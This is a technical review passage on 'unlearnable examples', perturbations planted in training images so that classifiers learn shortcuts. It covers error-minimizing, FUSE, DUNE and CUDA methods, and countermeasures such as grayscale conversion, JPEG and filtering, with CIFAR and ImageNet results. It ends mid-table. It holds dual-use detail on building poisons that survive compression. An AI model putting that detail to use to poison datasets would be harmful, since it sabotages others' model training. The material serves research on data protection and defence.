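Converting the training images with planted shortcuts to grayscale raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 24.47% to 90.06%, averaged over five training runs. A network trained on clean images reached 94.58% in colour and 93.04% in grayscale, so the conversion lowered accuracy only slightly. Adversarial training, until then the only countermeasure known to work well, reached 84.75% and needed much more computation.

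Grayscale conversion also made the altered images useful as extra training data. The researchers trained a network on a clean 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then added another 30% that was either clean or altered. Accuracy was 89.26% with the clean additions and 22.12 percentage points lower with the altered ones. In grayscale, it was 87.95% with the clean additions and only 0.54 points lower with the altered ones.

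Converting the images to grayscale did not help against the error-maximizing perturbations of Fowl and colleagues, and accuracy was low by the end of training in both colour and grayscale. However, networks needed several passes through the data to learn that cue, so a collector with a few clean images for checking could stop training early and keep much of the accuracy.

### Twelve methods sorted by surrogate

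Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, looked for a pattern in these successes and failures. They collected 12 methods and sorted them by how much training the surrogate had received before it shaped the perturbations:

- **Slightly trained surrogate.** This group contains the error-minimizing method, a variant that uses adversarial training (robust error-minimizing), NTGA, DeepConfuse and ShortcutGen, which trains a perturbation generator against a random, untrained network. The perturbations are smooth and differ strongly between colour channels.
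- **Fully trained surrogate.** These methods are the class-targeted error-maximizing one, self-ensemble protection (which combines several stages of one surrogate's training), TensorClog (which tries to make the training gradient vanish) and hypocritical perturbations (which lower the loss of a surrogate already trained on clean images). The perturbations are fine-grained.
- **No surrogate.** The synthetic separable perturbations consist of smooth patches, and the autoregressive ones of fine texture. Liu, Zhao and Larson treated the single altered pixel as an extreme case of high frequency, although it is no stronger at high frequencies than at low ones.

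The methods differ in many ways besides the surrogate's training, so the researchers also varied the training alone. They computed perturbations from one surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes through the data, both to lower its loss and to raise it. Both kinds of perturbation became finer as training went on, which indicates that the stage of training affects the patterns more than whether the perturbations lower or raise the loss. The hypocritical method also supports this conclusion, because it has the same aim as the error-minimizing method but uses a fully trained surrogate and produces fine patterns.

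Liu and colleagues hypothesized that perturbations computed from a network early in training are smooth because networks fit low frequencies first, a tendency called the frequency principle. Their experiment does not confirm this. The frequency principle applies to functions, not image patterns, so the explanation also requires a network early in training to respond more strongly to smooth patterns than to fine ones. That is plausible for a network trained on photographs, but they did not measure it. They also judged the perturbations' frequency by eye instead of calculating their spectra.

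The surrogate's design also affects the perturbations. In 2021, Liu and colleagues used a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, as the surrogate for the error-minimizing method and obtained perturbations that varied widely across the image. These reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 21.55% and DenseNet-121's to 15.84%, but hardly affected another multilayer perceptron (47.50%, against 48.66% on clean images). The smooth, coloured patterns seem to depend on convolution as well as on early training.

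### What each operation discards

Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with a weighted sum, in which green has the largest weight. A perturbation that changes the three values by +8, −8 and +8 changes the sum by only about −1.4, while one that changes all three by +8 changes it by the full 8. Because each pixel is converted separately, grayscale conversion removes colour contrast, whether smooth or fine, and leaves a smooth change in brightness intact.

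JPEG compression works on blocks of pixels:

1. The software converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels. Most programs then halve the resolution of the colour channels.
2. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, which range from a uniform block to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

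To display the picture, the software multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and adds the patterns together again. The rounding in step 4 removes most weak patterns. At quality 10, the setting Liu and colleagues used, the standard brightness table has a step size of 255 for the finest pattern. A checkerboard that alternates between +8 and −8 has a strength of about 53 on that scale, which is less than half the step size, so rounding removes it. At quality 90, the step size is 20 and the checkerboard remains.

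Uniform brightening, unlike most fine patterns, survives compression on average, though it becomes noisier. At quality 10, a block's average brightness is rounded in steps of 10 levels, while a perturbation can add at most 8. But the average brightness of blocks in photographs varies over many steps, so adding 8 levels moves about four blocks in five up to the next step and leaves the rest unchanged. Fine patterns are usually so weak in photographs that they round to zero, and a small planted addition rarely carries them past the half step needed to avoid this.

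Four perturbations of equal size show how the two operations differ:

| Perturbation | After grayscale conversion | After JPEG at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift (+8, −8, +8) | Nearly gone | Partly survives |
| Uniform brightening (+8, +8, +8) | Survives | Mostly survives |
| Fine checkerboard in colour | Nearly gone | Gone |
| Fine checkerboard in brightness | Survives | Gone |

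Reducing the bit depth is the simplest of the three operations. With 2 bits per channel instead of 8, each channel can take only four values, such as 0, 64, 128 and 192. A change of 8 levels then moves about one pixel in eight to the next value, a jump of 64. The average change over many pixels is still about 8, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image can often still find the cue.

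### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues call their countermeasure Image Shortcut Squeezing. They compressed only the training images, trained ResNet-18 on them for 60 passes and tested it on ordinary clean images. These results cover both kinds of surrogate and the single pixel:

| Training images | No compression | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% |
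| Error-minimizing | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% |
| One pixel | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% |

Grayscale conversion worked about as well on DeepConfuse (93.07% accuracy) and robust error-minimizing perturbations (92.84%) as on ordinary error-minimizing perturbations, but it left accuracy at 3.57% on self-ensemble protection. JPEG compression brought accuracy to between 79% and 86% for every method except NTGA, where it reached 69.49%. Most of these figures are close to the best JPEG allows, since even a network trained on clean images reaches only 85.38% with it.

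A collector who does not know which method the owner used can apply both operations. Accuracy was then between 69.86% and 83.09% for perturbed images and 83.79% for clean images. Bit-depth reduction was much less reliable, with accuracy of 36.46% for error-minimizing perturbations and 45.99% for class-targeted error-maximizing perturbations.

JPEG removes smooth cues as well as fine ones in these results, so at quality 10 it cannot tell them apart. Milder settings give a better test:

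| Training images | Quality 10 | Quality 30 | Quality 50 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.38% | 89.49% | 90.80% | 93.06% |
| Autoregressive | 85.15% | 89.17% | 86.11% | 54.41% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 84.37% | 87.57% | 82.25% | 8.06% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 83.87% | 84.82% | 77.98% | 11.97% |
| Error-minimizing | 81.50% | 70.48% | 54.22% | 21.98% |
| Synthetic separable | 78.69% | 42.11% | 33.99% | 26.66% |

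At JPEG quality 50, accuracy was at least 77.98% for every fine-grained method in this comparison except the single pixel, and at most 74.49% for every smooth one. These results support the sorting by eye better than those at quality 10 do, because JPEG generally rounds fine patterns more coarsely than smooth ones. The evidence is still indirect, since JPEG also rounds colour more coarsely than brightness.

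A later comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, largely confirms the main results. They trained each network with three random seeds. With grayscale conversion, accuracy was 89.09% for error-minimizing perturbations and 20.99% for class-targeted error-maximizing ones. With JPEG, it was between 78.91% and 81.58% for 11 of 12 earlier methods, but 43.31% for CUDA, which alters images by convolution. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) also compared JPEG with adversarial training, Mixup, Cutout and UEraser, another defence, and ranked JPEG first.

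Some figures are less reliable. For autoregressive perturbations, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy after grayscale conversion of 34.04% in one comparison and 69.37% in another, without explaining the difference. Wang and colleagues found 38.87%. Results from different papers are hard to compare because their experimental set-ups vary. *APBench*, a benchmark that tests attacks and countermeasures together, was a response to this problem.

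### Why ordinary augmentation mostly fails

Developers routinely alter training images at random to improve generalisation. Cutout hides a random square, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, and Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. All three slightly improved the network trained on clean images, but they mostly failed against planted cues:

| Training images | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
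|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.10% | 95.50% | 95.01% |
| Error-minimizing | 20.63% | 26.19% | 32.83% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 10.04% | 10.73% | 19.14% |
| One pixel | 67.94% | 76.40% | 45.06% |

A likely reason is that these operations leave the link between cue and label intact. A perturbation that covers the whole image remains outside the square that Cutout hides. Mixup blends two cues in the same proportions as their labels, so the cues still predict the mixed label. The one-pixel shortcut is the exception because a hidden or pasted patch can cover it completely. These figures also qualify Wu and colleagues' claim that strong augmentation cannot erase that shortcut.

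Mixup's benefit varies between experiments. It gave 51.01% for error-minimizing perturbations in the 2021 paper, better than 32.83% but far below the result for grayscale conversion.

Liu and colleagues also tried three smoothing filters. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removed the single pixel and restored accuracy to 85.16%. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours should remove fine patterns, but it also lowered the clean network's accuracy to 45.32%, so the result is weak evidence about the cues. Their Gaussian filter had a standard deviation of 0.1. If that is in pixels, the filter leaves an image practically unchanged, which would explain why it had almost no effect on most methods. So none of the three filters was a good test of whether a low-pass filter can remove the fine cues.

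### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training and JPEG produce similar accuracy on most of the 12 methods. Excluding the one-pixel shortcut, they average about 81.5% and 82.0%. When the network is trained on images with that shortcut, adversarial training gives much lower accuracy than JPEG, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found. The network reached 14.41% with adversarial training and 82.53% with JPEG. Wang and colleagues reported 40.28% for adversarial training, still about half the accuracy achieved with JPEG.

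Training on compressed CIFAR-10 images also took only a seventh as long as adversarial training. Both methods reduce accuracy on clean data by about ten points, whereas grayscale conversion reduces it by about two. A collector who knows that the cue is in the colour differences would therefore do best with grayscale.

Adversarial training helps a network resist adversarial attacks at test time, a benefit that compression does not aim to provide. In 2021, Liu and colleagues found that planted cues removed little of this benefit. Under a 20-step attack, an adversarially trained network reached 46.59% accuracy after training on clean images and 40.34% after training on images with error-minimizing noise.

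### Checking that the cue caused the failure

Low accuracy on clean images could have causes other than the planted cue, so Liu and colleagues tested the networks on images that contained it. Every network scored between 93.79% and 100% on images altered by the same method as its training set. When the researchers compressed those test images, the scores fell to between 10.06% and 25.39%:

| Training method | Clean test images | Altered test images | Altered, then compressed |
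|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 16.77% | 99.85% | 11.89% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 11.63% | 100.0% | 11.33% |
| One pixel | 17.50% | 99.83% | 12.61% |
| Hypocritical | 73.06% | 99.98% | 16.68% |

The difference in accuracy between clean and altered images is strong evidence that the networks relied on the cue. The effect of compression is less clear. If compression had removed only the cue from the images with hypocritical perturbations, the network should have scored about 73% on them, as it did on clean images. Its score of 16.68% suggests that compression also made the objects harder to recognise, because the network had not been trained on compressed images. Testing it on clean images compressed in the same way would have separated these two effects. The retraining results are better evidence that compression removes the cue, because a network trained on compressed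 images can learn to recognise the objects in them.

Liu and colleagues also tested each network on images altered by the other 11 methods. A network trained on error-minimizing images scored 20.31% or less on all of them, so the cue it learned was mostly specific to the perturbations in its training set. The network trained on hypocritical images scored 1.59% on class-targeted error-maximizing images. It apparently classified these images by the wrong-class patterns in their perturbations. Perturbations from separate methods can therefore contain related patterns when the surrogates that generated them were trained on the same photographs.

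### Two cues in the same image

To find out which cue a network learns more readily, Liu and colleagues added both the error-minimizing and the class-targeted error-maximizing perturbation to each image, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels in total. They trained a network on these images and tested it on each perturbation separately. It quickly reached high accuracy on the error-minimizing perturbations, but not on the error-maximizing ones. They concluded that networks more readily learn the low-frequency cue, which here was the error-minimizing perturbation.

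A second experiment shows what happens to the neglected cue. This time they averaged the two perturbations, which halves the strength of each:

| Training images | No compression | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% |
| Average of both | 36.07% | 18.93% | 84.62% |

Grayscale conversion made the network worse, although it removes the smooth cue that the network had preferred in the first experiment. The most likely explanation is that the network then learned the fine, error-maximizing cue, which is more harmful on clean images because it appears there in objects of the wrong class. If so, the network could learn the fine cue even at half strength, and had ignored it earlier because the smooth cue fitted the labels first, as gradient starvation would predict. It would also mean that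 removing one shortcut can expose another, so a collector cannot judge an operation by whether it removes the cue that the network currently uses.

### When only some images contain the cue

Perturbations have little effect when the training set also contains clean images, and compression can then do more harm than good. Liu and colleagues altered randomly chosen shares of CIFAR-10 and trained on the mixture:

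| Method and share altered | No compression | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, 10% | 94.37% | 92.60% | 84.61% |
| Error-minimizing, 80% | 86.63% | 90.96% | 84.93% |
| Error-minimizing, 90% | 79.57% | 89.69% | 84.40% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted, 80% | 88.42% | 85.93% | 84.51% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted, 90% | 85.98% | 83.18% | 84.36% |

The network did better without JPEG even when the error-maximizing method had altered 90% of the images. It had already learned to recognise the objects from the clean tenth, and JPEG mainly removed useful detail. Against error-minimizing perturbations, JPEG helped only when 90% of the images were altered. Someone collecting training images who cannot tell how many contain a cue therefore risks losing up to ten points of accuracy by compressing them all.

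The effect of later perturbations also depends on the share of images altered. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), accuracy with three newer methods ranged from 75.6% to 84.2% when 95% of the images were altered, and from 87.6% to 91.2% when 80% were. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a general belief that 20% clean data is enough to defeat such perturbations, and proposes a method designed to work despite the clean data.

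The researchers also altered every image of one class, automobiles, and left the other nine classes clean. Error-minimizing perturbations reduced accuracy on clean automobiles to 0.10%. JPEG compression raised it to 94.30% and grayscale conversion to 48.60%, although grayscale had worked better when every class was altered. JPEG also worked better against robust error-minimizing perturbations, with 90.40% accuracy compared with 34.40% for grayscale.

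Grayscale conversion probably leaves a weak remnant of the cue, such as the change of −1.4 levels in the earlier example. The network has to tell ten weak remnants apart when all ten classes have perturbations, but any sign of alteration predicts the label when only automobiles have one. The researchers did not test this explanation, but the result shows that which operation works better depends on how the owner distributes the perturbations across classes, as well as on their colour and frequency.

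### Other networks and larger images

JPEG compression also works for convolutional networks other than ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues trained four of them on the same perturbations. With JPEG, their accuracy was between 82.20% and 84.86% for error-minimizing perturbations and between 81.95% and 84.42% for class-targeted error-maximizing ones. A vision transformer reached only 56.33% and 57.35%, respectively. The comparison includes no transformer trained on clean images, so these lower figures may reflect the transformer's ordinary accuracy on such a small dataset rather than a surviving shortcut.

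On CIFAR-100, grayscale conversion raised accuracy with error-minimizing perturbations from 7.25% to 67.46%, close to the 71.79% reached on clean grayscale images. JPEG compression reduced accuracy on clean data more on this dataset, from 77.44% to 57.79%, probably because telling 100 classes apart requires more detail.

Results on larger photographs were weaker. The researchers used a fifth of the training images from 100 ImageNet classes:

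| Training images | No compression | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.04% | 58.24% | 58.20% |
| Error-minimizing | 31.52% | 49.78% | 49.88% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 11.12% | 44.70% | 18.16% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 24.64% | 24.30% | 44.74% |
| Synthetic separable | 26.32% | 31.42% | 30.78% |

The size of JPEG's blocks may explain part of this. An 8-by-8 block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 1/800 of a 224-by-224-pixel image. A pattern with a few cycles across the larger image is almost uniform within each block, and JPEG preserves uniform blocks best. This would explain why JPEG hardly helped against robust error-minimizing perturbations, whereas grayscale did. Wang and colleagues found the same difference on 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy was 24.23% with JPEG and 41.55% with grayscale. But they also found that both operations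 raised accuracy with synthetic separable perturbations to over 50%, so the low figures for that method may not be typical.

The original 2021 finding is especially uncertain on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues first found that grayscale conversion raised accuracy only from 4.88% to 8.52%. They then found that a bug in the official code for the error-minimizing method had given every image in a class the same perturbation. After they fixed it, the surrogate did not reach the required training accuracy on 100 classes. It did on ten classes, but the perturbations had very little effect. The smooth, coloured error-minimizing cue is well established on CIFAR-10 but much less so on large images.

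### Perturbations designed to survive compression

An owner who expects compression can design the perturbations with it in mind, which is easy for grayscale. In 2021, Liu and colleagues made error-minimizing perturbations change all three channels equally, so that grayscale conversion could not remove them. This restriction alone gave a weaker cue, and ResNet-18 reached 43.34% accuracy in colour and 44.67% in grayscale. When they also randomly cropped and flipped the images while computing the perturbations, accuracy fell to 25.98% in colour and 24.98% in grayscale.

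JPEG is harder to anticipate because rounding has no useful gradient. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, so the owner's algorithm cannot tell in which direction to move it. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbations. They tested versions of the error-minimizing method adapted to grayscale, to JPEG and to both, at the usual limit of 8 levels and at 16:

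| Perturbation | Limit | No compression | Grayscale | JPEG | Both operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to grayscale | 8 | 17.81% | 16.60% | 76.71% | 74.16% |
| Adapted to JPEG | 8 | 17.11% | 89.18% | 83.11% | 82.85% |
| Adapted to both | 8 | 48.93% | 46.29% | 69.48% | 66.26% |
| Adapted to both | 16 | 19.71% | 22.68% | 28.94% | 30.51% |

With perturbations limited to 8 levels, no version survived JPEG well. The version adapted to both operations also worked less well on uncompressed images, presumably because few patterns can meet both requirements within that limit. With a limit of 16 levels, the same version withstood every form of compression tested. Liu and colleagues say the results at 16 levels follow the same pattern as those at 8, but this version's results clearly do not. Their broader conclusion that adaptive perturbations fall short against compression therefore holds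 only at the smaller limit.

They also expected better adaptive methods to appear. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that using a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 75 made its perturbations substantially more robust to compression. The perturbations in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) kept classifier accuracy on ImageNet near chance across a wide range of JPEG settings.

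### Colour or smoothness

Grayscale conversion removes colour contrast at every frequency, so its success doesn't show that the cue is low-frequency, although it is often taken as evidence of this. Liu and colleagues correctly describe the perturbations as low-frequency patterns with large colour differences. Their results show that the colour differences matter, but not whether the smoothness does.

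In one experiment, they copied a single colour channel of each error-minimizing image into the other two instead of computing a weighted sum. This preserves every smooth change in the chosen channel and removes only the differences between channels. Accuracy still rose to 86.60% with red, 86.73% with green and 87.91% with blue. If a smooth pattern in one channel had been enough for the shortcut, accuracy should have stayed near 21%.

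The synthetic separable perturbations support the same conclusion. To adapt them to both forms of compression, Liu and colleagues made the patches grey and enlarged them from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 pixels. The network did not rely on the resulting smooth, colourless cue, and its accuracy without any compression was 93.01%, almost as high as on clean images. Larger patches also leave fewer values for distinguishing the classes, so the lack of colour may not be the only reason the cue had so little effect.

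Natural variation in brightness may explain both results, because it can hide a planted change in brightness. The three colour channels tend to become lighter and darker together, so the differences between them vary less and a small planted difference is easier to detect. If this is right, error-minimizing perturbations use colour for that reason, and the network's preference for smooth patterns may contribute little.

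Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the kinds of cue. They computed one perturbation that shifts the colour of a whole image by a fixed amount for each class, and another that varies from pixel to pixel:

| Perturbation | No compression | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift | 32.41% | 70.93% | 47.25% |
| Pattern across pixels | 28.59% | 18.68% | 80.66% |

JPEG removed the pattern across pixels almost completely but only part of the colour shift, which has zero spatial frequency. This fits the way JPEG rounds blocks. However, the experiment had no smooth cue in brightness alone and no fine cue in colour alone, so colour and smoothness varied together. The colour shift also had to meet image-similarity criteria instead of the 8-level limit, so the two perturbations may not have been equally strong.

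The same problem affects the experiment in which the network learned the error-minimizing cue and neglected the error-maximizing one. The two cues differ in purpose as well as in spatial frequency and colour. The error-minimizing algorithm searches for patterns that a network can learn fastest early in training, so the network learned this cue partly because of how it was made. The error-maximizing patterns also occur naturally in photographs of other classes, which makes them a less reliable cue. The difference in frequency may have contributed to the result, but one pair of perturbations is not enough to determine how much.

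A direct test of whether networks prefer cues because their spatial frequency is low would use one set of class patterns and change only their spatial frequency, first in brightness and then in colour, keeping their total strength constant. Measuring accuracy on each pattern after every pass through the data would show which one the network learns first. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2023 one includes such a test. They show that networks can rely on cues that simple compression removes, and that a surrogate's stage of training affects the kind of cue it produces, but these findings alone do not establish that low spatial frequency causes the preference.

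## Later poisons and the dispute over which frequencies carry the cue

Liu and colleagues described several kinds of planted cue as low-frequency. Three years later, in *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about unlearnable examples, which many researchers call poisons. They found that networks did better on clean test images after training on low-pass-filtered versions of the altered images, and concluded that the part of the perturbation that prevents learning lies mostly in the high frequencies.

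### The low-pass experiment

The filter removes every Fourier pattern above a cut-off frequency. Cai and colleagues measure frequency on a scale where 1 is the highest frequency that fits along a row of pixels. Their main cut-off was 0.5, which keeps patterns of up to eight cycles across a CIFAR-10 image, or about a fifth of the total.

They filtered images from five existing methods. Two were the error-minimizing and synthetic separable perturbations. The others were Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), Game Unlearnable Examples (GUE) and Provably Unlearnable Examples (PUE). ResNet-18 reached these accuracies on clean test images, with SVHN being a set of photographed house numbers:

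| Training images | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100, filtered | SVHN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 90.41% | 63.20% | 95.93% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 16.42% | 23.56% | 28.64% | 18.25% |
| Synthetic separable | 13.54% | 54.16% | 28.25% | 22.79% |
| TUE | 10.03% | 52.16% | 58.64% | 22.39% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 41.97% | 37.54% | 20.28% |
| PUE | 10.62% | 23.60% | 56.23% | 20.76% |

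The results are too uneven for such a general conclusion. Filtering removed most of the effect of TUE and PUE on CIFAR-100, but it raised accuracy with error-minimizing perturbations on CIFAR-10 by only seven points. On SVHN, it hardly helped against any method. When Cai and colleagues lowered the SVHN cut-off to 0.2, or about three cycles across the image, accuracy was above 60% for most methods. Much of the usable cue on that dataset must therefore lie between three and eight cycles, which is still low-frequency under the main cut-off.

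The unfiltered figures for error-minimizing and synthetic separable perturbations also match those reported by Huang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues to two decimal places. If Cai and colleagues took these figures from the earlier papers, the filtered and unfiltered networks may have had different training settings.

When a high-pass filter removed the low frequencies instead, all five methods still held accuracy below 24% at every cut-off, which suggests that their fine patterns are a sufficient cue. But a network trained on clean images without any frequencies below 0.9 reached 90.41% accuracy, which is surprising because photographs have very little power above that point. Either the filter removed less than it should have or the network learned from extremely faint detail, so the high-pass results need repeating.

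### Where the two results conflict

The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Of the 12 methods that Liu and colleagues sorted, Cai and colleagues tested only the error-minimizing and synthetic separable ones with the low-pass filter. Both belong to the smooth group, so the experiment included none of the perturbations that Liu and colleagues called high-frequency.

In both papers, smoothing does little against error-minimizing perturbations. A median filter tried by Liu and colleagues left accuracy at 21.70%, compared with 85.94% for a network trained on clean images with the same filter. Converting the images to grayscale restored nearly all of the accuracy. Both results are what one would expect from a smooth colour cue.

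The real conflict is over the synthetic separable perturbations. They consist of uniform 8-by-8 blocks and look smooth, yet low-pass filtering raised accuracy by about 40 points. The findings may differ because Liu and colleagues judged the perturbations by eye, which shows where most of their power lies, while filtering tests which part the network can use.

Suppose, for illustration, that the natural variance of a pattern is 1 at one cycle across the image and 1/64 at eight cycles, roughly as in photographs. The standard deviations are then 1 and 1/8. If someone adds the pattern at strength 0.5 to images of one class and subtracts it from images of the other, the change equals half a standard deviation at one cycle and four at eight, so the planted pattern stands out eight times more at the higher frequency. If the natural variation follows a bell curve, a rule based only on this pattern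 would be right 69% of the time at one cycle and more than 99.99% of the time at eight.

Gradient descent adjusts the weights on strong, smooth, low-frequency patterns faster. A network could therefore learn these patterns sooner in ordinary photographs and still detect a planted cue more easily in fine, high-frequency ones.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of what the filter removes. For a linear rule, the squared distance between two classes, in standard deviations, is the sum over all patterns of planted strength squared divided by natural variance. With variance proportional to 1/f² and a cut-off of eight cycles, the filter would keep these shares:

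| Planted pattern | Power kept | Squared distance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random noise | 19% | 4% |
| Random 8-by-8 blocks | 92% | 37% |

Filtering removes little of the blocks' power but most of their detectability, because the sharp edges between blocks contain high frequencies that are weak in photographs. This could reconcile the two papers. It also fits the filtered network's score of 54.16%, far below the 90.41% for clean images, since the smooth remainder would still be a usable cue. The estimate ignores colour and assumes a linear rule, so it does not establish that the network used the edges.

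At least one older method, Regions-4 (2022), adds a cue that low-pass filtering cannot remove, in the form of a coarse grid of patches. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) sharpened the images and then kept only the lowest cosine frequencies, trying cut-offs from 10% to 100% along each side. Accuracy with Regions-4 never exceeded 23.17%, compared with 14.04% without treatment. The same procedure raised accuracy from 18.41% to 67.23% for autoregressive perturbations and from 31.05% to 87.03% for the one-pixel shortcut. Liu and colleagues had placed both of these methods at the high-frequency end.

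### How FUSE spreads its cue

Cai and colleagues designed their own method, Full-spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization (FUSE), to leave a usable cue whichever frequencies a collector removes. A small network generates the perturbations, within the usual limit of 8 levels, while a surrogate learns from the altered images. Three additions to the error-minimizing approach spread the cue:

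- At every step, the algorithm deletes a randomly chosen band of frequencies from the altered image. The surrogate's loss on the correct label must stay low without that band, so the generator cannot rely on any single one.
- An entropy term rewards perturbations whose power is spread over many frequencies. If P(u, v) is the share of the power at one frequency, the entropy is −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v). It is zero when all the power lies at one frequency and highest when every frequency has an equal share.
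- The algorithm splits each altered image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part, and trains the generator so that the surrogate gives similar predictions for both. A related term keeps either part from changing much more than the other.

ResNet-18 reached 9.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without filtering and 10.13% with the low-pass filter, both close to guessing. Even with a limit of 2 levels, accuracy after filtering was only 15.53%. Most of the resistance to filtering comes from the random deletion of bands. Without random deletion, accuracy after filtering rose to 57.35%, compared with 15.13% without the entropy term and 17.00% without the terms linking the two halves of the spectrum.

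The 57.35% is also evidence that optimisation alone, without the random deletion, produced a cue that depended mainly on high frequencies. Liu and colleagues expected smooth patterns when the surrogate was still learning, as it was here. A surrogate's stage of training is therefore not enough to predict the frequency of the cue. The use of a generator and the other terms in the objective may also matter.

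FUSE is less resistant to strong compression on CIFAR-10 than its designers' summary suggests. They describe accuracy as close to guessing across a wide range of JPEG settings, but in their results, which combine JPEG with the low-pass filter, accuracy rose from 10.98% at quality 90 to 31.60% at quality 30 and 54.56% at quality 10. JPEG also rounds off faint patterns within the frequencies it keeps, so a cue that covers the whole spectrum can still be too weak to survive.

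The perturbations also had little effect on a network that could already recognise the objects. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a pretrained CLIP image encoder on altered CIFAR-10 images. FUSE lowered its accuracy from 90.52% to 86.24%, and none of the five older methods lowered it by as much as one point.

### Shifting the average colour

A poison can also survive compression by changing the average level of each colour channel. Wang and colleagues' method DUNE, from May 2026, combines the colour shift and pixel pattern that they also tested separately. Both push the images of each class towards the class three places later in the list of labels. In CIFAR-10, for example, they push airplane images towards the cat class.

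The colour half adds the same three numbers to every image of a class, one to all the red values, one to the green and one to the blue. A search procedure tries different sets of three and keeps those that most often lead a surrogate model, tested at five stages of its training, to classify the images as the target class. The pixel half uses ordinary gradient steps and the 8-level limit.

ResNet-18 reached 13.26% accuracy after training on the combined images. Converting them to grayscale left accuracy at 10.18% because the pixel pattern survived. JPEG compression left much of the colour shift in place, so accuracy rose only to 28.88%. ECLIPSE, which cleans images with a generative model, was the best of seven countermeasures and gave 57.49%.

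Rescaling each channel of each image to the same average can remove a uniform shift, which a low-pass filter cannot do. Wang and colleagues combined this normalisation with JPEG and reached 67.97% accuracy. The same treatment gave about 80% on older perturbations, so some trace of the cue probably remained. One source could be pixels that the shift pushed to the limits of the brightness scale, because normalisation does not restore them.

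The strength of the colour shift may matter more than its frequency. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shift with a coarse pattern of 4 or 16 regions, which is also smooth, JPEG compression restored accuracy to about 81%. But the colour shift does not have to stay within 8 levels. The search limits it by three measures of image similarity. One of these, the signal-to-noise ratio, would by itself allow a change of about 25 levels in every channel. The comparison therefore does not show that a uniform shift would survive JPEG better than a regional pattern of equal strength.

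### A different blur for each class

The Convolution-based Unlearnable Dataset (CUDA), from 2023, blurs the images instead of adding a pattern to them. Each class has its own random filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of the pixel and its neighbours. The network can then learn to recognise the type of blur.

A simple blur in one row of pixels shows what kind of cue this is. Let each new value be the old one plus a times each of its two neighbours, divided by 1 + 2a so that a uniform row stays the same. Two classes with different values of a keep the following shares of each pattern's strength:

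| Pattern | Class with a = 0.1 | Class with a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of the highest frequency | 93% | 85% |
| Highest frequency | 67% | 25% |

The cue lies in the relative strength of coarse and fine detail. The change in each pixel depends on the photograph, so clear sky hardly changes but fur changes a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, therefore call the change multiplicative noise, unlike the additive noise of most other methods.

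Grayscale conversion and JPEG compression are poorly suited to removing this kind of cue. If all three channels have the same filter, blurring an image and then converting it to grayscale gives the same result as converting it first, so the class differences remain. JPEG rounds away the finest detail, but the blurred images have already lost detail, and some of the class differences at middle frequencies survive. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was 25.48% without treatment, 22.89% with grayscale conversion and 43.31% with JPEG.

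CUDA also changes images much more than most other methods. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average perturbation length of 6.63 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.49 for error-minimizing perturbations. Countermeasures designed for changes of at most 8 levels do not cover changes that large. The blur is visible, so CUDA gets its resistance partly by dropping the requirement that altered images look normal.

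Kim and Sandoval-Segura applied the filters to test images to confirm that a network trained on CUDA images relies on the blur. The network classified 93.17% of the test images correctly when each had its own class's blur, and 6.38% when each had the next class's blur.

### Random sharpening and random distortion

Sharpening is the obvious response to blur, but it does not break the link with the label if every image receives the same sharpening. A class's blur followed by a fixed sharpening filter is still a filter specific to that class. Kim and Sandoval-Segura therefore drew the sharpening weights at random for each image, then removed the higher frequencies. ResNet-18 gave these results, with ImageNet-100 being 100 classes of ImageNet:

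| Treatment of CUDA images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
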